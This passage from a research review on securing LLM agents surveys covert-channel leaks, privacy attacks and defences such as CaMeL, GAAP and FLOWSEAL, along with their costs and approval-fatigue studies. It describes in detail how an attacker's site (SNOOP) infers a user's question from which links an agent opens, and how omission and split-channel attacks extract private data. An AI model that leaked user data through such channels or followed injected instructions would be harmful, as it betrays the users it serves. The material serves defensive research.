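This threat model assumes that the policy, the taint tracking and the approval process are trustworthy, so it would not by itself lead anyone to look for a bug like CaMeL's lost label. Narisetty and colleagues propose a broader protocol that includes forging the origin of data, optimising text against the deployed check, looking for leaks through the system's behaviour and manipulating the person who approves exceptions. Testing that manipulation requires real people who face a realistic number of requests, since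 a simulated user who approves everything or nothing reveals little about how often an ordinary person would make a mistake.

The results should list breaches of the guarantee separately from harm outside it, along with the system's utility and the number of approvals it requested. For harm outside the guarantee, the attack success rate shows how much risk remains in ordinary use. The rate matters much less for the guarantee itself, because one reproducible breach refutes the guarantee and failed attacks only make it more credible.

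## Can private data leak through the assistant's choices?

A test that records who received which data can still miss a leak, because an assistant can reveal a secret without sending it. Suppose a user has just been made redundant and asks her assistant, which can read her email, to find advice on household budgets. The assistant finds a website with separate guides for new parents, students, pensioners and people who have lost their jobs, and opens the last one. Its request contains only the address of a public page, but the site's owner can reasonably infer that she has lost her job.

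A covert channel conveys information through behaviour, such as which link the assistant opens, instead of through the content of a message. In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026) connects this to the much older computer security problem of stopping a program entrusted with data from signalling it through routes not meant for communication. Metere, who works for a security vendor, concedes that no defence can eliminate the leak, since an assistant can always convey one bit by sending or withholding a message. A defender can only limit how much data leaks and how fast.

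### Counts, errors and delays

*Operationalizing CaMeL* describes three such leaks in programs of the kind CaMeL runs. The number of times a loop repeats may depend on private data. For example, if a program fetches the same harmless page once for every unpaid bill, the website's log shows how many unpaid bills the user has. An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition can also reveal something about the secret, since an outsider may notice whether the next step happened. Finally, the delay between two requests may depend on the private data the program handled in between.

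The paper suggests capping loops, combining repeated requests into one, handling success and failure the same way, and padding sensitive operations to their longest running time. It offers no measurements of the leaks or these remedies. It also recommends switching to CaMeL's strict mode whenever private data determines the length of a loop, and then blocking or confirming any call that changes something. That rule would also have to cover page fetches, which usually change nothing but still leave an entry in someone else's log.

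### How much one choice can carry

A choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so opening one of four links carries at most two. A series of *n* such choices can distinguish *k*ⁿ cases, so six error-free choices among four links can distinguish 4⁶ = 4,096. A nine-digit number holds about 30 bits, so a hijacked assistant could reveal one through 15 such four-link choices without sending any of its digits.

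Real assistants don't choose so reliably. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured six covert channels in web browsing. In each test, the assistant needed one of four references, and the researchers tried to work out which one from the requests that reached their server. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

| What the attacker observes | Maximum per signal | Tests with a usable signal | Correct when there was a signal |
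|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request arrives | 1 bit | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| Which link the assistant opens | 2 bits | 98.7% | 93.8% |
| How many requests arrive | 2 bits | 90.2% | 73.5% |
| The order of three requests | 2.6 bits | 94.1% | 67.9% |
| The delay before a request | 2 bits | 87.3% | 58.6% |
| How much data the assistant downloads | 2 bits | 41.5% | 62.4% |

The choice of link was the most reliable signal, and it needed only one request. If each choice were independently correct 93.8% of the time, an attacker would get all six right about 68% of the time. In practice, errors accumulated faster. When the researchers narrowed a topic through four levels of detail, they identified it 49% of the time, compared with the 77% expected if errors were independent. Fine distinctions are probably harder for the assistant to make.

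An attacker can't avoid this by offering more links at once. Accuracy fell to 50% with 16 clearly different links and to 13% with 16 links that overlapped in meaning.

### Reconstructing a question from the links opened

Liang and colleagues built a system called SNOOP that uses this channel to work out what a user asked. The attacker runs a website and can add a reference to it on a page the assistant visits. The attacker doesn't know the question or the topic of that page, can't see the assistant's traffic to other sites, and can't alter the assistant or its model.

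SNOOP works like a game of twenty questions. The attacker's site offers links on broad subjects, and the link the assistant opens determines the next, narrower set. The site stores these choices between visits and returns to broader subjects when the assistant stops responding. It never requests private data, and the assistant follows whichever links look most useful for its task.

The researchers tested four agents (Codex, OpenHands, IterResearch and Open Deep Research), each with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The agents worked on 500 questions from the question-and-answer network StackExchange and 378 dialogue turns from conversations with 26 fictional users whose personal details are on record. SNOOP needed about six rounds of links per question.

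To score the reconstructions, the researchers compared them with the concepts in the original question, giving half credit for a near match such as a broader term. Precision is the share of the attacker's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true answers that the attacker found. F1 combines the two in a way that stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

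On the StackExchange questions, SNOOP had an average F1 of 0.89, with precision of 0.87 and recall of 0.92. On the personal profiles, which cover facts such as where someone lives and what they do for a living, its F1 was 0.80. In a test on Codex with GPT-5.5, replacing the agent's real choices with random ones cut the F1 for concepts from about 0.8 to 0.1, which shows that nearly all the information came from the choices.

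The 0.89 excludes the questions for which the attacker got no usable series of choices, about 6% of them. Counting those as complete failures would lower it to roughly 0.84. For the concepts in the dialogue turns, the same correction lowers the F1 from 0.79 to about 0.66. The F1 was 0.93 for finance questions but 0.63 for technology questions, perhaps because the links on offer were easier to tell apart in some fields.

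The set-up gave the attacker an important advantage. The researchers ran the tasks beforehand and, in a stored copy of the web, added their reference to 2,600 of the pages the agents had visited early on. A real attacker would have to get a link onto pages that the victim's assistant happens to visit. That is easy for someone who runs a popular site or can post in its comments, but much harder for someone who wants to target a particular person.

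The tests also involved research tasks, with no access to an inbox or bank account. SNOOP recovers a question's topic and what that topic implies about the user. It would be of little use for stealing a passport number, because the number's digits don't affect which link is most useful for any ordinary task. To steal the number, an attacker would have to hijack the assistant with an injection that the model obeys.

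### Why existing defences made little difference

Liang and colleagues repeated the tests with four defences in place: spotlighting, a pair of filters on the assistant's incoming and outgoing data, a check that each action serves the user's task, and FIDES, which checks the labels on data. None lowered the F1 score by more than 0.03.

The filters had nothing to remove, since the requests contained no private data. The task check allowed the requests because opening a relevant reference serves the task. In the same environment, conventional injections that try to send a secret out directly succeeded far less often, in 0.38% of trials, although the researchers counted a success only when the complete secret arrived word for word. An assistant can therefore do extremely well in an ordinary injection test and still reveal what its user is researching.

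The result for FIDES doesn't contradict its designers' claims, which cover only data that the assistant sends directly. It is also weak evidence about the original system, because Liang and colleagues tested a version they wrote themselves. They labelled the user's question as confidential. Under a strict confidentiality policy, a model that had read the question could not have contacted any public website, which would have stopped both SNOOP and the research. The agents kept browsing, so the tested version presumably applied a looser rule.

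The user is unlikely to notice the attack. In the tests on Codex with GPT-5.5, answers given during the attack covered 87% of the concepts in the accepted StackExchange answers, compared with 93% without the attack, and were typically about 1.3 times as long.

### Fetching everything and choosing in private

A proposed defense, Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval (SOR), separates fetching pages from choosing among them. When the assistant reaches a page, the harness downloads the pages linked from it, up to a fixed limit and without regard to the user's question or the assistant's memory. The model then browses these local copies, so the attacker doesn't see which one it picks. If the model needs a page outside the local collection, the harness requests it along with randomly chosen others, in random order.

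| What the attacker reconstructs | | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in StackExchange questions | Without SOR | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| | With SOR | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Personal profiles | Without SOR | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| | With SOR | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.39 |

(The researchers averaged F1 over individual cases, so it differs slightly from the figure that the average precision and recall would give.)

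SOR hides the true answers among false ones without removing them. An attacker looking for five concepts would end up with a list of about 16, four or five of them correct. The attacker would have much more trouble telling which ones are correct, but would still learn something from a list that includes the user's illness.

An attacker might also be able to shorten the list by comparing lists over time. If a user keeps returning to the same subject while the random pages change, the subject that appears in every list is probably the real one. Liang and colleagues did not test an attacker who had adapted to SOR, so the 0.39, like other results from fixed attacks, may not hold against one who has. SOR also can't conceal the search that led the assistant to the first page, because the search engine receives the full query.

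With SOR, the assistant fetched 27.9 pages per StackExchange question instead of 6.5. It used up to 1.3 times as many tokens, and the model took about 1.3 times as long. The fetching itself needs no model. A personal assistant would also encounter some links in emails and account pages that, unlike public reference pages, confirm or cancel something as soon as anyone opens them. The harness would have to leave those links out, and each omission would again leak a little information to the attacker.

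### What GAAP would and would not stop

Liang and colleagues didn't test GAAP, but its rules give some indication of how it would perform. That depends mostly on where the private information is.

Suppose the user asks for "a diet that suits my condition", and the condition is an entry in GAAP's private database. Any choice the plan makes from that entry carries its taint, including the choice of a link. Before the assistant opened the first page that would reveal her condition, GAAP would ask the user whether it may share that information with the unfamiliar website. If she refused, SNOOP would get none of its six answers. Stanley and colleagues claim that GAAP resists this kind of leak, in which the presence or absence of a call reveals private data.

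If the user instead types "I have diabetes, what should I eat?", GAAP doesn't taint her prompt, because it treats it as public. The assistant could then open one diabetes page after another without GAAP connecting those choices to her illness. GAAP might still ask her about data from an earlier page or file, but the question wouldn't mention diabetes. GAAP would probably have done little to protect the StackExchange questions, which were all prompts of this kind, or what the fictional users said about themselves in conversation.

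Tainting the whole prompt, as Stanley and colleagues suggest for a future version, would close this gap. GAAP would then need the user's approval for every new website the assistant tried to visit for the task. A user who had asked for an hour's research would soon start approving every request.

GAAP records which items a party may receive, but not how much of them. If the assistant's choice among four links depends on the user's medical notes, GAAP asks the user whether the website may receive the notes, even though the choice reveals at most two bits. A user who refuses may lose a harmless lookup. If she agrees and lets GAAP store the permission, the website may receive the notes themselves and all later choices based on them. Metere proposes a running budget of bits for each destination, which would at least distinguish a single choice from a long series, but somebody would have to estimate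 how many bits each choice reveals.

GAAP may also miss leaks through timing. Its taints cover the calls inside a branch and end where the two paths meet again. If one path takes much longer, the arrival time of the next, untainted call could show which path the plan took. Stanley and colleagues' claim covers whether the assistant makes a call, but not when. In Liang and colleagues' measurements, timing was the least accurate of the six channels, so this gap probably matters less than the untainted prompt.

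### Telling the truth by leaving it alone

An assistant can also reveal information through what it leaves unchanged. Shim and colleagues demonstrate this with a shared page, in a study of outsiders who interact with the assistant without planting overriding instructions. The attacker fills the page with true and false statements about someone and asks the assistant to tidy it by removing whatever doesn't match its records. The assistant deletes the false statements, which confirms the remaining ones even though it has written nothing private.

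An attacker can learn the answer to one yes-or-no question from each statement the assistant keeps or deletes, so ten statements can reveal up to ten bits. The attacker has to guess the possibilities in advance, so the method is better for checking a suspicion than for discovering something unexpected.

The researchers devised two more attacks. The first presents the disclosure as joint work, such as filling in the assistant's part of a shared document. The second makes the request in one channel and has the assistant disclose the data in another, so the conversation with the request contains nothing private.

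They tried all three on defences that rely on a model to judge what is private. One defence was a strict procedure, written into the assistant's instructions, for checking who is asking and getting the owner's consent. Another told the assistant to consider privacy norms before each action, and a third used a model to filter outgoing messages. The table gives the share of sensitive items that leaked in 105 scenarios, with an older attack in the first row for comparison.

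| Attack | Consent procedure | Privacy-norm instructions | Model-based filter | FLOWSEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating the data's owner | 1.9% | 14.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| Joint work | 52.2% | 89.9% | 62.2% | 0.5% |
| Omission | 75.6% | 67.7% | 54.2% | 2.3% |
| Split channels | 43.8% | 43.8% | 63.9% | 2.2% |

The consent procedure came from an automated search for instructions that would defeat earlier attacks, and it did defeat them. It failed against the new ones because its first step applies only when the assistant recognises a request for information. Assistants given simpler consent instructions from an earlier round of the same search leaked less under all three new attacks. The assistants ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. The joint-work attack worked about as well against GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but these are older models too.

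### The check in FLOWSEAL

FLOWSEAL, Shim and colleagues' own defence, places a check between the assistant and its tools. Labels on the user's sensitive records name their owner and the people allowed to receive them. When the assistant tries to write or share something, ordinary software identifies the recipient, allows the action if the user trusts them, and blocks it if the user has banned them. For any other recipient, if protected records could be involved, a separate model compares the proposed text with those records and classifies it as "safe" or "blocked".

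This model doesn't receive the conversation, so it doesn't matter how convincingly the attacker described the task. The check runs even when the assistant doesn't think privacy is at stake. Because the model has access to the records, it can detect that a tidied list matches them, which a filter that checks only the outgoing text could not do. Across eight attacks, including some from other researchers' test suites, between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items leaked.

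FLOWSEAL completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for the strict consent procedure. But in tests where the data's owner would have agreed to sharing if asked, the assistant often didn't ask, and FLOWSEAL shared only 32.7% of the records. The other defences in that comparison shared between 61.0% and 85.6%.

Shim and colleagues also tried the omission attack on real Gmail and Notion accounts they had set up for the purpose. PrivacyChecker, an advisory checker, let 34.7% of the sensitive items through, and FLOWSEAL let none through. However, the researchers counted a leak only when a sensitive fact appeared word for word in something the assistant wrote. In the example they describe, the assistant had drafted a list of verified entries, which is a more obvious disclosure than silently leaving those entries in place.

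### The model that remains

FLOWSEAL's proof of confidentiality makes a large exception for mistakes by the comparing model. When the researchers replaced every answer from the model with "safe", the leak rate for the joint-work attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. With "blocked" as every answer, the leak rate was 1.3%, but the assistant completed none of the harmless tasks. The fixed software ensures that the comparison takes place, but the outcome still depends on a model in most of the cases that matter.

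Shim and colleagues report that the model sometimes misses paraphrases and sometimes blocks text that merely mentions a record. In one of their examples, it approved a vaguely worded draft and then blocked the assistant's attempt to post it. They add that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look harmless on their own. Sensitive details that nobody has registered as protected records get no protection, and one health detail leaked this way.

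The comparing model also reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so an attacker could try to make it answer "safe" through an injection in the draft. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model, partly because OpenAI claims six times fewer failures. That claim covers only direct injection.

FLOWSEAL probably wouldn't stop SNOOP. Its software compares the user's records with what the assistant writes or shares, but it carries out reading actions, such as opening a web page, immediately and checks only the results for protected records. Even if FLOWSEAL checked the request, the comparing model would receive only the address of a public page, which doesn't resemble anything in the user's records.

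## What isolation costs in permissions, failed tasks, money and time

FLOWSEAL kept nearly every protected record from outsiders, but it withheld two thirds of the records whose owners would have agreed to share them. Every defence that isolates private data has a drawback like this, and researchers disagree about whether it is small enough. Stanley and colleagues say GAAP only slightly affects how many tasks an assistant completes. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences in *AgentDyn* and concluded that almost all either let too many attacks through or block too much legitimate work.

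Researchers also disagree about how much to expect of users. With CaMeL, FIDES and GAAP, sometimes only the user can decide whether to go ahead. CaMeL's designers concede, in a passage Willison quotes, that "user fatigue" makes this hard to get right. Willison adds that even careful people make mistakes, citing security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

### A small loss on AgentDojo

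CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% without a defence. This amounts to losing about one in twelve of the tasks that an undefended assistant could do.

The loss can be much larger in other set-ups. The strict mode that Choi and colleagues tested more than halved the number of completed tasks. A newer model doesn't necessarily help. Stanley and colleagues found that CaMeL completed far fewer tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol than on the older GPT-5, so they used GPT-5 for their comparison. Even on GPT-5, CaMeL completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than GAAP did.

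AgentDojo is also an easy test for a system that plans in advance. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the assistant to change its plan. If the user asks the assistant to pay a bill in a named file, for example, a planner can tell from the request alone that it must read the file and then send the money.

### AgentDyn and the unexpected next step

Li and colleagues wrote the 60 tasks in AgentDyn by hand so that each requires replanning. The tasks cover shopping, managing code on GitHub, and everyday errands such as downloading an electricity bill. On average, a task takes 7.1 steps and involves 3.2 applications, compared with 3.5 and 1.4 in AgentDojo. The simulated services also respond to the assistant's actions. For example, when the assistant requests an invoice through a web form, an email with the invoice attached arrives in the inbox.

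Every task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, so a defence can't do well by ignoring all instructions in untrusted content. The attacker's text appears only where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as an advertisement on a web page. Pairing the tasks with 28 attacker goals gives 560 security tests.

If a user asks the assistant to buy a desk lamp, a planner that sees only this request might write a program that searches a shop, puts a lamp in the basket and checks out. At checkout, the shop asks for a one-time password that it has emailed to the user. An ordinary assistant would read this message, find the password in the inbox and enter it. The fixed program has no step for opening the inbox, so the order fails. The planner could have included a branch for one-time passwords, but another shop might ask for a delivery slot or offer a substitute, and each possibility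 needs its own branch.

The table shows some of Li and colleagues' results. All the defences ran on GPT-4o except Meta SecAlign, a hardened version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI detector | 0% | 0.9% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
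| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

The detector mistook helpful instructions for attacks. Progent's rules became less accurate as the number of available tools grew, and over a long task they came to block almost every useful action. CaMeL had a perfect security score but completed no tasks with any of the models tested, so the score has no practical value.

Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's zero to its fixed plan, which is probably the main reason but may not be the only one. *AutoDojo* classes 18 of the 60 requests as fully specified, and a fixed program might be expected to complete a few of those. *AutoDojo* leaves CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each setting, so unsuitable policies could also have blocked some tasks. Li and colleagues also told the assistants to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, so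 a system that sensibly stopped to ask would get no credit. Stanley and colleagues cite the zero but did not try to reproduce it.

Meta SecAlign had the best balance of the defences tested, and Li and colleagues suggest that training may be more practical. But they describe their own attacks as relatively weak against the latest models, and Nasr and colleagues had already broken Meta SecAlign with adaptive attacks. AgentDyn is therefore better evidence of the defences' drawbacks than of how well they protect.

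### Replanning at the price of wider taint

GAAP can handle the shop's unexpected reply by having the model read it and write a second plan, but every call in that plan then carries the reply's taints. These may include the user's home address, which the shop already has and could have repeated. GAAP might therefore need the user's permission to share the address with the email service before it searches the inbox for the password, even though the search doesn't contain the address.

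GAAP completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as an ordinary assistant when both ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. It did 10% worse on AgentDyn and failed two more of Stanley and colleagues' own 20 tasks. Replanning therefore appears to recover most of the performance CaMeL loses on AgentDyn, although the CaMeL results come from older models.

In about 4% of the AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, GAAP failed because its plans have to include instructions for later model calls before the results of earlier steps are known. In one purchase, the plan included an instruction never to attempt the checkout again, whatever happened. The shop then asked for a one-time password and a second attempt, but the assistant did not try again.

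In another task, the plan called for the quarantined model to find the most recent email about resetting a password. The model picked one from a suspicious sender, and the rest of the plan used it without checking it. An ordinary assistant completed this task, perhaps because it could reconsider its choice after seeing the sender.

### Money and time

CaMeL's published overhead is 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended assistant, according to Narisetty and colleagues. Stanley and colleagues' measurements come from newer models:

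| | Ordinary assistant | GAAP | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5 |
| Input tokens, AgentDojo | 1.09 million | 1.22 million | 1.78 million |
| Output tokens, AgentDojo | 0.04 million | 0.53 million | 1.01 million |
| Cost of AgentDojo | $6.68 | $21.96 | $12.38 |
| Cost of AgentDyn | $21.57 | $58.80 | Not run |

CaMeL looks cheaper than GAAP here only because GPT-5 costs much less per token. At GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, CaMeL's tokens would have cost about $39.

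Running both suites cost $80.78 with GAAP, 2.9 times the $28.25 it cost with the ordinary assistant. Most of the extra cost comes from output tokens, which are six times as expensive as input tokens. GAAP used 9.6 times as many output tokens as the ordinary assistant because its plans include steps for several outcomes, only one of which happens. The model may then write some of the unused steps again in the next plan.

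An AgentDyn task cost about 98 cents with GAAP and 36 cents without it. At ten such tasks a day, a user's bill would rise by roughly $190 a month. Stanley and colleagues expect to reduce the extra cost with a more compact planning language, or by having the model write steps only when they are needed.

GAAP took an average of 188 seconds per task, compared with 28 for the ordinary assistant. Calls to the model took up nearly all of that time. Three minutes may not matter for an errand that runs in the background, but it is a long wait for someone who wants to know when their next meeting starts. The tests did not use GAAP's interactive mode, which answers simple questions without writing a plan. The researchers also assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so the 188 seconds presumably exclude the time a real person would spend reading and answering approval requests.

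### How often GAAP asks

Stanley and colleagues counted the questions GAAP asked in 100 tasks. They wrote 20 of the tasks, and a language model wrote the other 80 as variations. GAAP asked 3.8 questions per task when it didn't store the answers and 1.5 when it did. About half the questions were about sharing data with the model's provider. Excluding those, storing the answers reduced the number from 1.9 to 0.8 per task.

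Storing answers avoided roughly 230 questions over the whole test, but 50 of those came from one early task, which required 57 questions without stored answers and 7 with them. The variations also reused many of the same tools and data, which favours a system that remembers permissions. Someone who often deals with new companies and people would benefit less.

Conseca asked the user only 0.2 questions per task, but it often let a model decide that a disclosure was safe, and it failed to stop several of the attacks in the privacy test. The low number of questions therefore doesn't mean that it made better use of the user's attention.

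GAAP's utility results on AgentDojo and AgentDyn depend on the assumption that users approve every request. Such users would also approve disclosures to an attacker, so these results describe GAAP with its protection effectively switched off. In the privacy test, by contrast, the researchers supplied suitable permissions, mostly in advance, and GAAP stopped every attack. Real users will sometimes refuse a harmless request, which would lower GAAP's utility, and sometimes approve a dangerous one, which would leak data. The tests on the two public suites measured neither effect.

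The researchers checked permissions when they measured utility on their own 20 tasks, and no task failed because GAAP asked for too broad a permission. This is encouraging, but the people answering the permission requests had designed the system and knew what each task needed.

### How people answer repeated requests

People who see many permission requests tend to stop reading them closely, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so users may approve this many without being careless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve, which suggests they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command.

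Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Once per session, the text of a permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had seen 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so nothing of their own was at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these requests with auto mode, in which a model reviews each action. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, but Johann Rehberger showed that it can itself be attacked. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for several of its plans, so the choice between human and automatic review now affects people who don't write code.

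Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 such people. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and a second relied on an automatic reviewer. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

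The standing rules reduced the number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among people with rules than among people who judged every action. The size of that difference is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.1 to 32.1 points. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. In this group, 148 unwanted actions went ahead, 133 of them because the participant approved them when asked. The rules didn't reliably save time once setup was included.

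Yan's figures imply that people who judged every action blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones, which is much better than Anthropic's testers did. However, there were only 18 requests, and they described everyday actions instead of commands. Seven of the 18 were unwanted, whereas a real attack might be one request among thousands, and people are worse at spotting rare events. None of the unwanted actions came from an attacker trying to make a request look innocent.

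GAAP's questions might work better than the requests in either study because they name the data and the recipient. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that automatic approval by users contributed to 80 of them and uninformative requests to 31. A typical uninformative request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A question about sending feedback.txt to a particular address is easier to understand, but Stanley and colleagues didn't test whether ordinary users would answer such questions correctly.

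Storing the answers also risks turning a mistake into a lasting rule, as when a tired GAAP user approves a disclosure without choosing "just once". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. Lasting refusals, however, are an advantage. One practitioner in the study refused several requests, saw the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. In GAAP, a stored refusal covers that item and recipient even if the model tries a different tool.

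### Ways to ask less

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that the usual comparison exaggerates the drawbacks of isolation. Researchers often require the protected assistant to work without human help, then compare it with an undefended one that, in real use, would stop for approval before each consequential action. The paper instead counts the approvals each assistant needs and the tasks it can complete without any.

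Its own system, Prudentia, adds policy-aware planning to FIDES. The planner model receives the labels and the rules, so it can look for a way to complete the task without needing approval. Before opening untrusted text, it must give a reason and list its planned next actions. The results below are for AgentDojo with o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. Prudentia's approval count is calculated from the reported 2.9-fold reduction.

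| Assistant | Approvals over all completed tasks | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asking before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary, with labels and policy checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, but Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%). The approval counts aren't directly comparable with GAAP's 1.5 questions per task, because Prudentia treats the user's request as trusted and prompts the user about actions that break a policy, while GAAP prompts the user about each new pairing of private data and recipient.

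Prudentia also lets the user endorse a piece of untrusted text as a whole. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions. But if an attacker has added an eleventh item and the user misses it, Prudentia treats that item as trusted too. The researchers assume that a person would notice and stop an attack, so the experiment doesn't show how often users would miss one.

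Private data has no equivalent shortcut. The researchers considered letting users approve a private item for general release but decided against it because whether sharing is appropriate depends on the situation. A user can override a blocked disclosure, but Stanley and colleagues note that Prudentia doesn't save the decision for later tasks.

The MiniScope paper describes a system that limits an assistant's permissions by scope. Scopes are the parts into which online services divide access to an account, such as reading email or sending it. MiniScope works out the smallest set of scopes a task needs and asks the user to grant them temporarily or permanently. An assistant that only has to summarise the inbox would then be unable to send email. But if the task includes sending one email, the scope for sending doesn't limit who receives it or what it contains, so MiniScope can't replace GAAP's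 checks on disclosures.

Software could also answer permission requests on the user's behalf. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studies how people make these decisions, with the aim of automating them. Stanley and colleagues say GAAP could use personalised AI decisions, but it would lose its guarantee because a model would again decide what to disclose.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

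To settle the question of utility, researchers would need to run CaMeL, GAAP, Prudentia and a hardened assistant on AgentDyn with the same current model. CaMeL's designers should write its policies, and every system should be able to consult a user who knows which disclosures each task requires. If CaMeL still completed almost nothing, its fixed plan would be the likely cause, but if it completed a third of the tasks, the original set-up would explain much of its reported score of zero.

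A benchmark can't show whether users make good decisions. Measuring this would take a trial of several weeks in which ordinary people use an assistant for their own errands and researchers occasionally add a request to send realistic but fake private data to an outsider. These requests would have to be rare, since people who expect an attack every day will read more carefully than usual. One group could use GAAP, another approve every consequential action, and a third rely on an automatic reviewer.

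The researchers would record how many of the planted disclosures each group let through, how many legitimate ones it refused, how many errands it completed and how long people spent answering questions. They should also count the people who turned the protection off. GAAP would be worth its extra cost to many users if its users caught most of the planted disclosures and kept it on. If they approved most of the planted disclosures, GAAP would be enforcing permissions that didn't reflect what they wanted. At the end, the researchers could show GAAP's users their stored permissions and ask which ones they would still grant.
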